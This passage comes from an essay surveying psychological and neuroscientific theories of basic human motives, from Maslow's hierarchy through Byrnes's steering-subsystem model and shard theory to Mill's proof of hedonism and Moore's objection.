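The most famous list is in Maslow's *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943), which sorts needs into five groups: physiological needs such as food, then safety, love, esteem, and self-actualization, meaning becoming everything one is capable of becoming. "A musician must make music," he wrote. On this view, the violinist at forty is meeting a basic need when she plays, whatever her reason for starting.

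Maslow claimed that people want their lower needs met first, and that a hungry person will start to miss friends once she has enough to eat. His paper is more cautious than most textbooks and doesn't contain the pyramid they usually draw. He thought each need emerges gradually as the one below it is met. He illustrated this with figures he admitted he had made up, in which the average citizen has satisfied 85% of her physiological needs, 70% of her safety needs, 50% of her love needs, 40% of her self-esteem needs and 10% of her need for self-actualization.

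He also listed seven kinds of exception. Some artists create even though they are hungry and lonely. People who have been out of work for years may never again want more than food. A man who has never gone hungry may give up his job to keep his self-respect, and then want it back after starving for six months. Martyrs give up everything for an ideal, which Maslow explained partly by saying that a secure childhood helps people bear hardship later. He added that his claim is about what people want, which they may not act on. With so many exceptions, it is hard to say what would refute him. If a starving woman gives away her bread, he could say that she wanted the bread more but didn't act on it, or that a secure childhood helped her bear the hunger.

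The evidence is best for the needs at the bottom of the order. In 1944 and 1945 the physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues half-starved 36 healthy young men for about six months. The men became obsessed with food, and many of them collected recipes and lost interest in sex. But they were conscientious objectors who had volunteered to help famine victims, and most of them kept to the diet, so hunger did not control everything they did.

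There is much less support for the order higher up. In 1968 Douglas Hall and Khalil Nougaim published a study of 49 young managers at the telephone company AT&T, whom researchers had followed for five years. If Maslow was right, managers who came to feel secure should have cared more about the next need up. Hall and Nougaim found little sign of this. Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the research in 1976 and found little clear support for either the order or five separate groups of needs. But most of these studies were of people with jobs and enough to eat, so they were poor tests of what happens when people lack the basics.

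### Asking 123 countries

Louis Tay and Ed Diener had a much wider range of people to work with. In 2011 they published an analysis of answers that 60,865 people in 123 countries had given to the Gallup World Poll between 2005 and 2010. They used the answers to measure six needs:

- food and shelter, for example whether people had had enough money for food in the past year
- safety, for example whether they felt safe walking alone
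- social support, for example whether they had someone to count on in an emergency
- respect and pride
- mastery, for example whether they had learned something
- autonomy, for example whether they had chosen how to spend their time.

Tay and Diener compared these answers with three measures of well-being. People had rated their lives on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best, and had reported their recent positive and negative feelings.

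In every region of the world, people who had met more of their needs tended to report greater well-being, even after Tay and Diener took income into account. People's ratings of their lives were most closely related to meeting basic needs for food and shelter, while positive feelings were most closely related to social support and respect. Negative feelings were most closely related to basic needs, respect and autonomy. People also rated their lives more highly if others in their country had met their own needs.

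People tended to meet the social and psychological needs in a fairly consistent order across countries, but whether they had met the needs for food, shelter and safety depended heavily on where they lived. The link between any one need and well-being was also largely independent of whether people had met the others, so people who often went hungry still tended to feel better if they had friends.

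Diener told the University of Illinois news bureau that Maslow's theory was "largely correct", since people around the world tend to be happier when these needs are met. He thought the main departure from the theory was that people can report good relationships and self-actualization without having fully met their basic needs. This is stronger evidence against the textbook pyramid than against Maslow, who expected most people to have partly met all five needs.

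Tay and Diener also didn't test his central claim, because they didn't ask people which of two missing things they wanted more. A hungry woman may feel better for having friends and still want bread first. And since they compared people at one point in time, some of the links may be caused the other way around. Cheerful people, for example, may find it easier to make friends.

In 2025 Tyler VanderWeele, Byron Johnson and colleagues reported similar findings in the first results of the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of about 200,000 people in 22 countries. Several rich countries did well on financial security but worse than some middle-income countries on meaning and relationships. That would be surprising if people had to be materially secure before they could find life meaningful, although people in different countries may use different standards to rate how meaningful their lives are.

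### Needs that people may not want

Deci and Ryan's three needs are autonomy, competence and relatedness, which is closeness to other people. Their theory grew out of research on what people do without being paid. In 1971 Deci found that students he had paid to solve puzzles later spent less free time on them than students he had not paid. He and Ryan later argued that rewards can make people feel controlled, which frustrates their need for autonomy.

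Deci and Ryan use "need" to mean something that people must have in order to thrive, whether they want it or not, as sailors needed vitamin C before anyone had heard of it. In 2015 Beiwen Chen and colleagues tested this on about a thousand students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Students whose three needs were met tended to be better off, and how much they said they wanted them met made little difference. This is good evidence for the theory, but it also means that the theory isn't quite about basic drives, because Deci and Ryan could be right about what is good for people even if many people don't seek it.

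Kennon Sheldon and colleagues (2001) compared the three needs with seven others. They asked students in the United States and South Korea to describe a very satisfying event and then rate how much it had involved each of the ten needs. Autonomy, competence and relatedness ranked near the top, along with self-esteem. Money, popularity and physical health mattered less. But healthy, well-fed students will rarely choose a meal as the most satisfying event of their month, so the method favours needs that people have only partly met.

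### Finding motives in questionnaires

Some psychologists use statistics to decide how many motives there are. They ask people many questions, then use factor analysis to find groups of questions whose answers are correlated.

Suppose a questionnaire has two statements about food and two about company, such as "I love to eat" and "I love parties". Answers to statements on the same topic correlate at 0.6, and answers to statements on different topics at 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. If each statement contributes one unit of variation between people, there are four units to explain.

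The simplest form of the method finds the combination of answers that captures the most variation. Here that is the sum of all four answers, which captures 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2 units, or half the total. The next best combination, the food answers minus the company answers, captures 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2 units, or another 30%. An analyst could therefore report one motive, a general love of enjoyment, that explains half of the variation. Or she could rearrange the two combinations into one motive for food and one for company, which together explain 80%. Analysts have rules of thumb for choosing how many motives to report, such as stopping when each further factor adds little, but these rules often give different answers.

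Reiss and Havercamp (1998) had to make many such choices in *Toward a Comprehensive Assessment of Fundamental Motivation*. They began with 25 possible motives, drawn from earlier lists, research on motivation and the American manual of mental disorders. They dropped thirst because it explains little of what people do. Then they gave 401 people 328 statements about what they liked, wanted or hated. They had expected 24 factors, but a rule of thumb suggested 12. They tried every number from 10 to 20 and chose 15 because it was the easiest to interpret.

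Reiss and Havercamp kept only 110 of the statements, discarding any that fitted no factor or more than one, and wrote new ones to strengthen the 15 factors. In a second group of people, 17 factors were easiest to interpret. In a third group, 15 were again easiest, and they explained 53% of the variation. Reiss and Havercamp then merged pain and anxiety to shorten the questionnaire. When they tested a 15-factor model on 398 new people, it fitted closely. Reiss later added a sixteenth desire, for saving things.

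The final test shows that people's answers to these statements fall into roughly these groups, but the researchers had already spent three rounds choosing statements that would form them. *Broad Motives in Short Scales* describes a German questionnaire, based on a different theory, that measures five motives: security, arousal, power, prestige and achievement. Its factors also fitted very well in a sample of 1,243 people. A questionnaire's factors can therefore fit the answers to its own questions without showing how many motives humans have.

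More fundamentally, factor analysis cannot detect a primitive desire that everyone shares equally, because it works on differences between people. Reiss and Havercamp ran into this problem when almost everyone agreed with some of their statements. They changed "My personal honor is very important to me" to a stronger claim that fewer people would accept. If everyone hated pain equally, no pain factor would appear, even if every other desire came from the wish to avoid it.

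Reiss and Havercamp argued that their results count against theories that treat doing things for their own sake as a single motive. Their 15 factors were largely unrelated, with no correlation above 0.29. But motives with a common origin could be just as weakly correlated. Suppose all children start out seeking pleasure, and some happen to find it in books, some in football, some in both and some in neither. As adults, their curiosity and their love of exercise could be unrelated, although both came from the same drive.

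Reiss also said in *Fundamental goals and values identified*, an Ohio State University news release about the research, that there seems to be no "fixed hierarchy of values true of all people". If he meant that people differ in what they care about most, his questionnaires support that claim, but they don't refute Maslow, whose claim was about what people want when they are deprived.

### Values in a circle

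Shalom Schwartz asked people to rate values, such as honesty or wealth, as guiding principles in their lives. He expected to find ten broad values, because people have bodies, deal with one another and depend on groups. He described the ten in 1992: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

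Schwartz then made a map of the answers, placing values close together if the same people tended to rate them highly. The values formed a rough circle. Power lies next to achievement and opposite universalism, because people who care most about getting ahead tend to care less about everyone's welfare. Schwartz and others have found roughly the same circle in dozens of countries.

The circular arrangement of Schwartz's values is better evidence about human motives than his count of ten. Schwartz thinks that neighbouring values shade into each other, so where one ends and the next begins is partly a matter of convenience. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided the same circle into 19 values.

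Pleasure appears only once among Schwartz's ten basic values, as hedonism. When Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared dozens of countries in 2001, benevolence typically came first, hedonism about seventh and power last. This is not a serious problem for inferential hedonism, because people may value kindness for the good feeling it gives them without thinking of their own pleasure as a guiding principle. They also know that kindness sounds better than pleasure or power, which may affect their answers.

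### Brains and ancestors

Jaak Panksepp studied animals instead of using questionnaires. In *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, Panksepp (2011) reported that electrical stimulation of evolutionarily old regions deep in the brain produces seven kinds of emotional arousal, which he named in capitals: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY. SEEKING drives an animal to explore, CARE drives it to look after its young, and PANIC/GRIEF is the distress of separation. According to *Affect before diagnosis*, a 2026 paper on using these ideas in psychiatry, he also drew on studies of brain damage, drugs and brain chemistry.

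An early experiment shows how this method can distinguish motives that someone who saw only the behavior might attribute to a single aggressive drive. As a student, Panksepp used electrodes to produce two kinds of attack in rats, an angry attack on another rat and a quiet, predatory bite at a mouse. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* describes how the rats would work to turn off the current that caused the angry attack and to turn on the one that caused the quiet attack. Later research linked the quiet attack to SEEKING.

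Panksepp took this as evidence of what the rats felt, but Berridge has shown that an animal can work for stimulation without enjoying it. Panksepp's count of seven also leaves out hunger, thirst and disgust, which he treated as feelings of other kinds, so he never meant it as a full list of basic drives. And an electrode can reveal only the systems that produce recognisable behaviour in the animal.

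Still, the seven systems are hard to reconcile with the view that pleasure and pain are the only two basic drives. *The Role of Nature and Nurture for Individual Differences* groups four of them as positive (SEEKING, LUST, CARE and PLAY) and three as negative. If Panksepp is right, pleasure and pain are better seen as a way to sort or compare these systems than as their common source. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, have proposed systems like these as a starting point for AI values.

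After comparing the 20 lists, Aunger and Curtis made their own. They complained that many lists are circular in the same way as Harlow's "manipulation drive". To avoid this, they began with the problems our ancestors had to solve. An animal has to survive and reproduce, and it can do so by looking after its body, changing its surroundings or improving its skills. From this they derived eight needs, and then 15 human motives for meeting them.

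Aunger and Curtis list fear and disgust separately because predators and parasites can both damage the body, but running away doesn't help much against parasites. They also include a motive for justice, because large groups of strangers can cooperate only if someone punishes cheats.

This is an improvement on inventing a drive for each behaviour, but other psychologists who started from evolution arrived at different lists, partly because some considered only social life. Evolution may also have solved a problem without creating a separate motive for it. For example, Aunger and Curtis say people have a motive to hoard, but someone who has gone hungry once can work out that it is wise to store food.

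Aunger and Curtis point out that their 15 motives include those that earlier authors mention most often. Some of this agreement comes from their definitions. They count power as a form of status, and achievement as a mixture of curiosity and play. They exclude autonomy, one of Deci and Ryan's three basic needs, because they think it requires self-awareness and long-term planning, which they define as going beyond motivation.

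| Author | Method | Basic motives |
|---|---|---|
| Maslow | Mostly clinical experience | 5: physiological needs, safety, love, esteem, self-actualization |
| Deci and Ryan | Experiments and surveys on what helps people thrive | 3: autonomy, competence, relatedness |
| Reiss and Havercamp | Factor analysis of questionnaires | 15 (later 16), including curiosity, food, family, honour, order, power and vengeance |
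| Schwartz | Ratings of guiding principles | 10, including security, achievement, hedonism and benevolence |
| Panksepp | Mainly brain stimulation in animals | 7: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic/grief, play |
| Aunger and Curtis | Reasoning from evolutionary problems | 15: lust, hunger, comfort, fear, disgust, attract, love, nurture, hoard, create, affiliate, status, justice, curiosity, play |

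### Which desire came first

The overlap between lists is some evidence that they describe something real, but the 20 lists were not all made independently. Reiss and Havercamp took ideas from a list that Henry Murray published in 1938, and Murray said that his list was not very different from McDougall's. The case for affiliation and curiosity is stronger because it also has evidence that doesn't depend on earlier lists, from experiments in which Harlow's monkeys sought contact and solved puzzles.

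Even a perfect list of what adults want would not show which wants are primitive. Reiss and Havercamp tried to ask only about what people want for its own sake. They included "Sex is very important to me", for example, but left out statements about sex as a way of getting to know someone. But a person can agree that sex is very important to her because it makes her feel loved. The wording of a statement can't rule this out, and people may not know their own reasons.

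A correlation between two desires does not show whether either produced the other. Suppose a survey finds that people who want status also tend to want money. They may want money because it brings status, or status because it brings money, or they may have grown up with parents who praised them for both. Their survey answers could be the same in all three cases.

Researchers could learn more by questioning the same people repeatedly from childhood. At nine, the violinist would probably have rated her father's approval far above music, and at forty she might do the opposite. Such answers would show that her love of music came later, but not that it grew out of the wish for approval. To help find out whether it did, researchers could compare her with children who took the same lessons but whose parents never praised them, and see how many were still playing at forty.

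## Theories of how inborn drives attach to learned ideas

Even if such a comparison showed that the violinist's love of music grew out of a wish for approval, that wish would need explaining too. Nerves from the tongue reach roughly the same place in every baby's brain, so it is easy to see how genes could build a circuit that treats sweetness as good. It is harder to see how they could do the same for the idea "my father is proud of me", which forms only after birth, in brain cells that nobody could have identified in advance. The same problem arises with "justice" and "my good name", which can motivate people more strongly than sweetness does.

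Several researchers have recently tried to explain how an inborn drive could attach to a learned idea. Some want to understand how people come to care about each other because they hope to build AI systems that care about people. Most of their work appears in forum posts and preprints, and much of it is speculative.

### What genes can't point to

Alex Turner (2022) explains the problem with an example from AI in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. Suppose engineers want a program to value trees. It will probably learn a concept of a tree during training, but nobody can know beforehand where in its network that concept will be or what form it will take. The engineers therefore can't write a rule in advance that inspects the network and counts the trees the program believes exist.

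Turner argues that genes can't do this for a brain either. They help build the whole brain, but they can't include a circuit that fires only when a person thinks about one particular subject, such as death, family, cheating on a partner or someone else's higher status. But they can build a detector for something the senses supply directly. Fibres from the eye arrive at a predictable place, so a circuit there could respond to the shape of a cute face and trigger reward.

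Perhaps everyone's concept of a person forms in about the same part of the brain, where an inborn circuit could connect to it. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth divide up their work very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual spot would miss the concept, yet blind people still care about others. This argument rules out only one way of finding the concept. Turner accepts that evolution might have found another, and has guessed the chance that genes can reach several such concepts at under 4%, then 8%, then 3%.

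One commenter on the essay replied that animals were regulating hunger and avoiding danger long before they had a cortex. The older circuits still do this, and the cortex senses their effects in the body, such as a racing heart. Since the cortex learns to predict these sensations, its concepts become tied to them. The thought of a stranger with a knife triggers the old chemical fear response, and the person plans to stay away. On this view, learning connected the concept of a dangerous stranger to a signal that was already there, so genes never had to locate the concept. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked whether anyone knew it to be true of abstract concepts.

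Another commenter pointed to imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows any large thing that moves nearby, normally its mother. It soon learns what she looks like and then follows only her. If a person is there instead, it follows the person. The commenter thought that sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy might also begin with crude detectors that learned concepts later replace. Turner answered that a chick can see its mother, so imprinting doesn't show that genes can attach a drive to an abstract idea.

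Neither side thinks genes contain the idea of justice, and Turner also expects simple inborn circuits to guide what people learn to value. They disagree about whether crude signals can attach reliably to abstract ideas. Mistakes may be the best evidence, because if anger at cheats began with a crude detector, it should sometimes be triggered by the wrong things, as when someone kicks a chair that has bruised his shin.

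### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes has proposed a detailed mechanism. He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify its circuits. It can act without learning, as when a mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead. It also supplies the primary rewards.

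Each part processes sensory input separately. Signals from the eye, for example, go both to the visual cortex, which learns to recognise almost anything, and to a brainstem area that responds to a few simple patterns. Predictors connect the two parts. Each one receives whatever the cortex is currently representing and learns to predict one reaction of the steering part, such as salivating or tensing up.

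Suppose a woman is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the floor. Her brainstem detects the movement, makes her tense and forces her attention onto the spider. The predictor therefore links tension with spiders rather than with Taylor Swift. Later the word "spider" may be enough to make her tense, although no gene encodes the word.

Byrnes uses a cake to show how the same machinery could produce a plan. In his example, he first tasted prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake, two years ago, without expecting much. His cortex registered the flavour, while inborn circuits in his brainstem made him salivate and signalled that something very good had happened. His predictors had forecast a mild reaction, so they adjusted, and from then on they predicted something good when he thought of eating this cake.

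In Byrnes's model, the brain keeps thoughts that score well and drops those that score badly. After someone has eaten and enjoyed a cake, an idle memory of it gets a slightly positive score. The thought of getting another slice scores higher, and a plan to ring the bakery scores higher still, so the person tends to move from daydreaming to planning to picking up the phone. This is much like temporal-difference learning, which passes value back along a chain of events, but here the chain is made of thoughts, and the process can work even if the person has never rung that bakery before.

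An obvious objection is that a brain that worked like this might daydream all day, because vividly imagining a mouthful of cake brings the cake to mind more strongly than walking to a cash machine does. Byrnes answers that the brain learns early to tell plans from fantasies, because plans more often lead to eating cake. That is plausible, but he admits that he has no rigorous model of this step, which matters most for a goal ten years away.

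He also describes ordering a cake for next week while feeling sick. The steering part makes anything that seems to lead to eating unappealing, including the call to place the order. He might call anyway by thinking of himself as a sensible person who plans ahead. A want that began with sugar can thus depend on how a person likes to see himself, a motive that is much harder to trace to the brainstem.

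### Where the cell types are

Recent maps of the mouse brain offer some support for Byrnes's division. Researchers sorted millions of cells by which genes were active in them and found thousands of types. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the variety is greatest in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, rather than in the cortex and cerebellum, which have the most neurons. Different areas of cortex contain mostly the same types in slightly different proportions.

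Chen and Macosko explain this with Byrnes's two parts. A general learning system can grow by adding copies of the same unit, the way engineers enlarge a neural network. Inborn reactions have little in common with one another, so each needs its own circuit. In rodents, researchers have produced thirst, itching and nausea by stimulating specific groups of cells, many of them in these deep regions.

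The variety of cell types is a finding, but the explanation for it is a proposal. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring it and for help with the writing, so their paper is not independent support for his theory. Their own example of a complicated inborn circuit is the one for swallowing, which coordinates dozens of muscles but isn't a motive, so a count of cell types can't give a count of drives. Similarity between areas of cortex also doesn't prove that the cortex starts out blank, since genes could wire the same types of cell together in different ways. The maps are consistent with a brain that has many inborn drives, and they make it harder to believe that the steering part is too simple to hold more than two, but they don't show that compassion is an inborn drive.

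### How a child might come to want approval

People have dedicated nerves for tasting cake but not for detecting approval from others. In the essay *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests how an inborn drive could still attach to approval. He later turned the essay into a preprint, most recently revised in May 2026.

Suppose the young violinist finishes her piece and her father turns to look at her. Inborn circuits detect a face and a voice, and they switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking about a person". For a fraction of a second, this signal also stops her attending to the state of her own body, so her concepts of feelings can follow her thoughts about her father instead. He is beaming, so her concept of delight becomes active. A predictor that learned from her own past delight responds as it would to her own. But because the signal is on, the steering part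 treats the delight as his.

What happens next depends on whether she regards him as a friend or an enemy and on how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes draws this as a circuit, which one could write as

reward = friend or enemy × stakes × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose "friend or enemy" is 1 or −1, the stakes run from 0 to 1, and the other person's pleasure runs from −10 to 10. Her father is a friend whose opinion matters a lot to her, so his delight might be worth 1 × 0.9 × 10 = 9. The delight of a small cousin who adores her might be worth only 1 × 0.2 × 10 = 2. Byrnes noticed something like this in his own nine-year-old, who craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about that of an adoring four-year-old. If a hated rival is miserable, the result is −1 × 0.5 × −10 = 5, which is positive, so she gloats.

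So far this explains why she would want her father to be happy. Byrnes thinks the same circuit also makes her want him to be happy with her. It responds most strongly when someone looks straight at her or calls her name, and at such moments that person is usually thinking about her. The rewards therefore tend to come when other people are pleased with her. Predictors then extend the effect to people who aren't there, so the thought of what her father would say can move her even when she practises alone. If this is right, a child can want approval without having an inborn concept of it.

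Byrnes also tries to explain why kindness and the wish for approval don't always go together. On his account, someone who barely reacts to people in the distance, but does react to eye contact, would learn mainly to want approval. Many autistic people find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, and he suggests this leaves them with a weaker wish for approval but ordinary compassion. He predicts that people who are hard to arouse, such as thrill-seekers, care more about status relative to compassion. He hasn't checked this, and says it isn't a strong prediction.

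Byrnes is very confident in the crude detectors and the predictors, but calls the social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the "thinking about a person" signal might be. A bigger worry is that the theory depends on moments of inattention to one's own body, which Byrnes says are too short for people to notice, so introspection can't confirm them. He suggests finding the brainstem's face detector and tracing its connections, which would at least show whether anything like the "thinking about a person" signal exists.

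### Reward shapes wants without being wanted

In their shard theory, Turner and the computer scientist Quintin Pope argue that people do not necessarily pursue the rewards their brainstem produces. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the AI research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time these thoughts form a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. In this theory, a person's values are the collection of all such influences.

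In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner describes a man eating pizza with friends. Just before the first bite, the man is thinking about his friends, the way to the restaurant and the slice in his hand. Reward strengthens those thoughts, so he comes to want pizza and company. If he had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", reward would have strengthened that thought instead, and he would have become slightly more like someone who wants reward for its own sake.

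Turner also discusses why people avoid addictive drugs. Mathematicians can prove that certain learning programs will end up with the most rewarding behaviour available, but the proofs assume that the program tries everything often enough. A man who has never taken cocaine feels no pull towards it, however rewarding it would be. He can also foresee that addiction would make him care less about his children, and because he cares about them now, he stays away.

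This view is close to reinforcement hedonism, with reward in place of pleasure. Reward explains which desires a person has, but the desires are for other things. So it is a mistake to infer that people want only reward because the brain learns by reward.

But Turner added in 2023 that the argument was about a family of programs in which reward adjusts behaviour directly, without a model of the world. People do have such a model, and a person who can predict what will be rewarding may start to aim at it. Turner also concedes a good deal to the hedonist by guessing that most people who weren't very hungry would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

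*The heritability of human values* criticises shard theory using behavioural genetics. Identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in their politics and religiousness, for example, which suggests that genes influence even very abstract values. But genes could do this without encoding any political ideas. If one child is born finding disapproval more painful than another does, the two may draw different values from the same upbringing. Political differences would then be heritable even if genes directly affected only a few crude drives.

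### Is there room in the genome?

An essay on the forum LessWrong goes further than Turner and claims that every want beyond seeking pleasure and avoiding pain is learned. In its example, a child who gets praise and treats for every A eventually craves the grade itself. On this view, people everywhere want respect and company only because having them brings rewards everywhere.

The main argument is that genes have too little capacity to specify anything more. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each in one of four forms, so it can hold about 6 billion bits. The brain has something like 100 trillion synapses. Even at one bit per synapse, a list of an adult's connections would need more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity, so the argument is right that nobody inherits such a list.

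But inborn drives would take up little of the genome. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guessed that describing all our inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. If the circuits took 5,000 lines of 50 characters, at 8 bits per character, they would need 2 million bits, about a thirtieth of 1% of what the genome can hold. Genes have many other functions, but there is still plenty of room for fifty drives like one towards smiling faces.

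The argument from capacity therefore shows that adult wants are mostly learned in their details, but not whether there are two inborn drives or thirty. The essay allows that social rewards are more striking to some people's brains than to others', which suggests that company may be rewarding from the start. Harlow's experiments also suggest this, since his infant monkeys clung to cloth mothers that had never fed them.

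### Values learned through language

Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, accepts that there are inborn drives but gives them a smaller role in adult life. When people are starving or freezing, their drives determine what they do. Millidge argues that in a rich country, where those needs are usually met, people instead follow their idea of what one should do, which they get mostly from their culture.

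In Millidge's account, the cortex learns about language and social life by predicting them, much as a language model learns by predicting text. It forms concepts such as "honest" and "loyal" because people talk about them so much. At first these concepts only help it predict what others will say. But parents use "honest" alongside "good", and praise often follows honesty, so the brain comes to treat honesty as good. Eventually the thought of acting honestly can trigger a reward signal by itself, which trains the person further. Rigoli thinks a learned value can enter the reward function, and this would be one way for that to happen.

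Value also spreads between ideas that people often mention together. A woman who supports one of a party's policies, and keeps hearing it mentioned with another, may come to like the second even though the two have no logical connection. Millidge thinks propaganda works this way. Fear passes from one cue to another in rats in a somewhat similar way.

Byrnes objected that status still strongly motivates people who are neither hungry nor cold. He saw no reason to count eating as a primary reward but not impressing one's friends. Millidge agreed that gaining status is rewarding in itself, but denied that it directly explains almost everything people do. Different groups grant status for different things, so even someone driven by status has to pursue what the people nearby value. Byrnes agreed, and thinks that social drives gave him his wish to act with integrity, but that he now feels it a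 little even when he is certain he won't be caught.

Byrnes also doubted that words matter so much, since people can value one meaning of an ambiguous word and not the other. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general, which language helps to shape. After these concessions, the two differ mainly about how strongly a learned value can motivate someone without the support of a drive. Neither has measured this, and Millidge calls the whole account speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects.

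### Taking over someone else's ends

In all the other accounts, a learned want gets its force from reward at some point. Rigoli suggests an exception, called imitative incentive learning, in which people can adopt an end just by seeing someone else pursue it. This differs from wanting to share after seeing a classmate win praise for sharing, because in that case the praise produces the want. Rigoli thinks evolution might have favoured adopting ends directly because it lets people draw fully on what others have learned, and because people who want the same things cooperate more easily.

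Small children are good at working out what other people are trying to do. In 1995 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff let 18-month-olds watch an adult try to pull apart a toy dumbbell and fail. The children then pulled it apart about as often as others who had seen the adult succeed. They had never seen the successful movement, so they must have copied the aim. This is better evidence that children copy aims than Bandura's doll experiment, in which they may have copied only the movements. But a toddler can copy an adult's aim briefly without adopting it as a lasting goal.

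Leann Birch found a longer-lasting change in 1980. She seated preschool children at lunch with classmates who preferred a vegetable that the children themselves liked less. By the fourth day the children tended to choose what their classmates chose, and their preferences were still different several weeks later. But they had also eaten the vegetable, so they may have grown used to its taste, or they may have enjoyed fitting in. There is strong evidence that people pick up one another's aims, but only weak evidence that they come to want those aims for their own sake without reward.

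### From fair shares to justice

The theories can be compared by how they explain a single abstract value, such as fairness. A four-year-old girl is furious because her brother has a bigger slice of cake. Her parents say "that isn't fair" and cut the slices again. Over the years she hears the word "fair" used about football, pocket money and prison sentences, and gradually learns what these cases have in common. At thirty she gives up her weekends to help a stranger who has been wrongly convicted.

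Byrnes would probably say that she learned to love fairness because people she looked up to were pleased when she was fair, and because she feels for the stranger. On Millidge's account, her love of fairness came largely from the other words she heard used with "fairness". In shard theory, she was rewarded for being fair on many occasions and formed many separate habits of fairness, and the courtroom resembles some of those occasions. Rigoli could add that she saw her mother fight for other people and took up the same cause.

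All of these explanations fit her, because the theories were built to explain people like her. To choose between the theories, researchers need cases where the predictions differ.

In 2010 Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, although their lives suggest that they cared far less about acting on those judgements. This favours Byrnes's view over a strong version of Millidge's, in which hearing and understanding moral language is enough to make people care about what it describes. But psychopathy involves many other differences, and Millidge also thinks reward helps turn a concept into a value.

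If shard theory is right, people should hold a value more strongly in some situations than in others, because each value grows out of particular situations. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Honesty in one setting only weakly predicted honesty in another. This fits the theory well, though a child who valued honesty equally everywhere might still give in where the temptation was greater.

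Migrants could provide another test. A man might move abroad and spend his days following the media of his new country, while all his friends and family still hold the values of the old one. Millidge's account suggests that his values will drift towards those in the media he follows, while Byrnes's suggests that they will stay close to those of the people whose approval matters to him. Testing Rigoli's idea would require a different case, in which a child adopts the aim of someone who gains nothing from her doing so and whose opinion doesn't matter to her.

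Byrnes's theory is the only one here that identifies a particular kind of cell group, so it is the easiest to refute. If researchers found his "thinking about a person" signal in mice, they could switch it off. If the theory is right, the mice would still recognise their companions but stop responding to their companions' feelings.

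## Whether felt good and bad are the source of value

Suppose one of these theories is right, that the woman who gives up her weekends for a wrongly convicted stranger learned to love fairness through praise and slices of cake, and that every other human desire grew out of pleasure and pain in a similar way. Ethical hedonism would still need a further premise about value to conclude that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and that fairness is good only for the pleasure it brings. Several philosophers have tried to supply that premise.

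### From "desired" to "desirable"

The best-known attempt is Mill's in *Utilitarianism*. He admitted that nobody can strictly prove what is good as an end, but he thought there could be evidence. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. In the same way, he thought, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. His argument goes roughly like this:

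1. If people desire something for its own sake, that shows it to be good in itself.
2. Each person desires his own happiness for its own sake.
3. So each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to all of them together.
4. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and its parts.
5. So happiness is the only thing good in itself.

Moore thought the fallacy in the opening step so obvious that it was "quite wonderful how Mill failed to see it". "Visible" means that people can see a thing, but "desirable" means that they ought to desire it, just as "detestable" means that they ought to detest it. People can desire bad things, so desiring something doesn't show that they ought to desire it. And if Mill just meant "desired" by "good", then when he told people that happiness is good, he told them only that they want it. Moore called defining goodness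 as a natural property the naturalistic fallacy.

On a kinder reading, Mill never confused the two words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* suggests that he treated desire as fallible evidence of value. Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*, develops the comparison with sight. When a tomato looks red to someone, she has evidence that it is red, though the lighting may be misleading and the tomato's redness is not the same thing as her experience. Similarly, part of wanting something is that it seems good, and anyone has to start from how things seem.

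This reading answers Moore's objection, but it makes the rest of the proof harder. If wanting a thing for its own sake is evidence that it is good, then people who want virtue, or the welfare of a stranger, for its own sake have evidence that these are good too. Mill can avoid this conclusion only by insisting that people want these things as parts of their own happiness. Batson's experiments make that unlikely, at least for the welfare of others. Sayre-McCord calls his own defence of the proof only "more than half-hearted", largely because he doesn't accept Mill's psychology.

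Reinforcement hedonism won't fill the gap. Moore was willing to allow that pleasure is always among the causes of desire. When he thought of a glass of port, the thought pleased him, and this pleasure helped to make him want the port. But what he wanted was the port, which he didn't have, and not the pleasure, which he did. If his desire was evidence that anything was good, it was evidence about port. So the more plausible of the two psychological theories gives ethical hedonists less help than the other would. (Moore also argued that a desire for pleasure alone could never have led him to port rather than wormwood. That is weaker, since a hedonist can say that he believed port would please him and wormwood wouldn't.)

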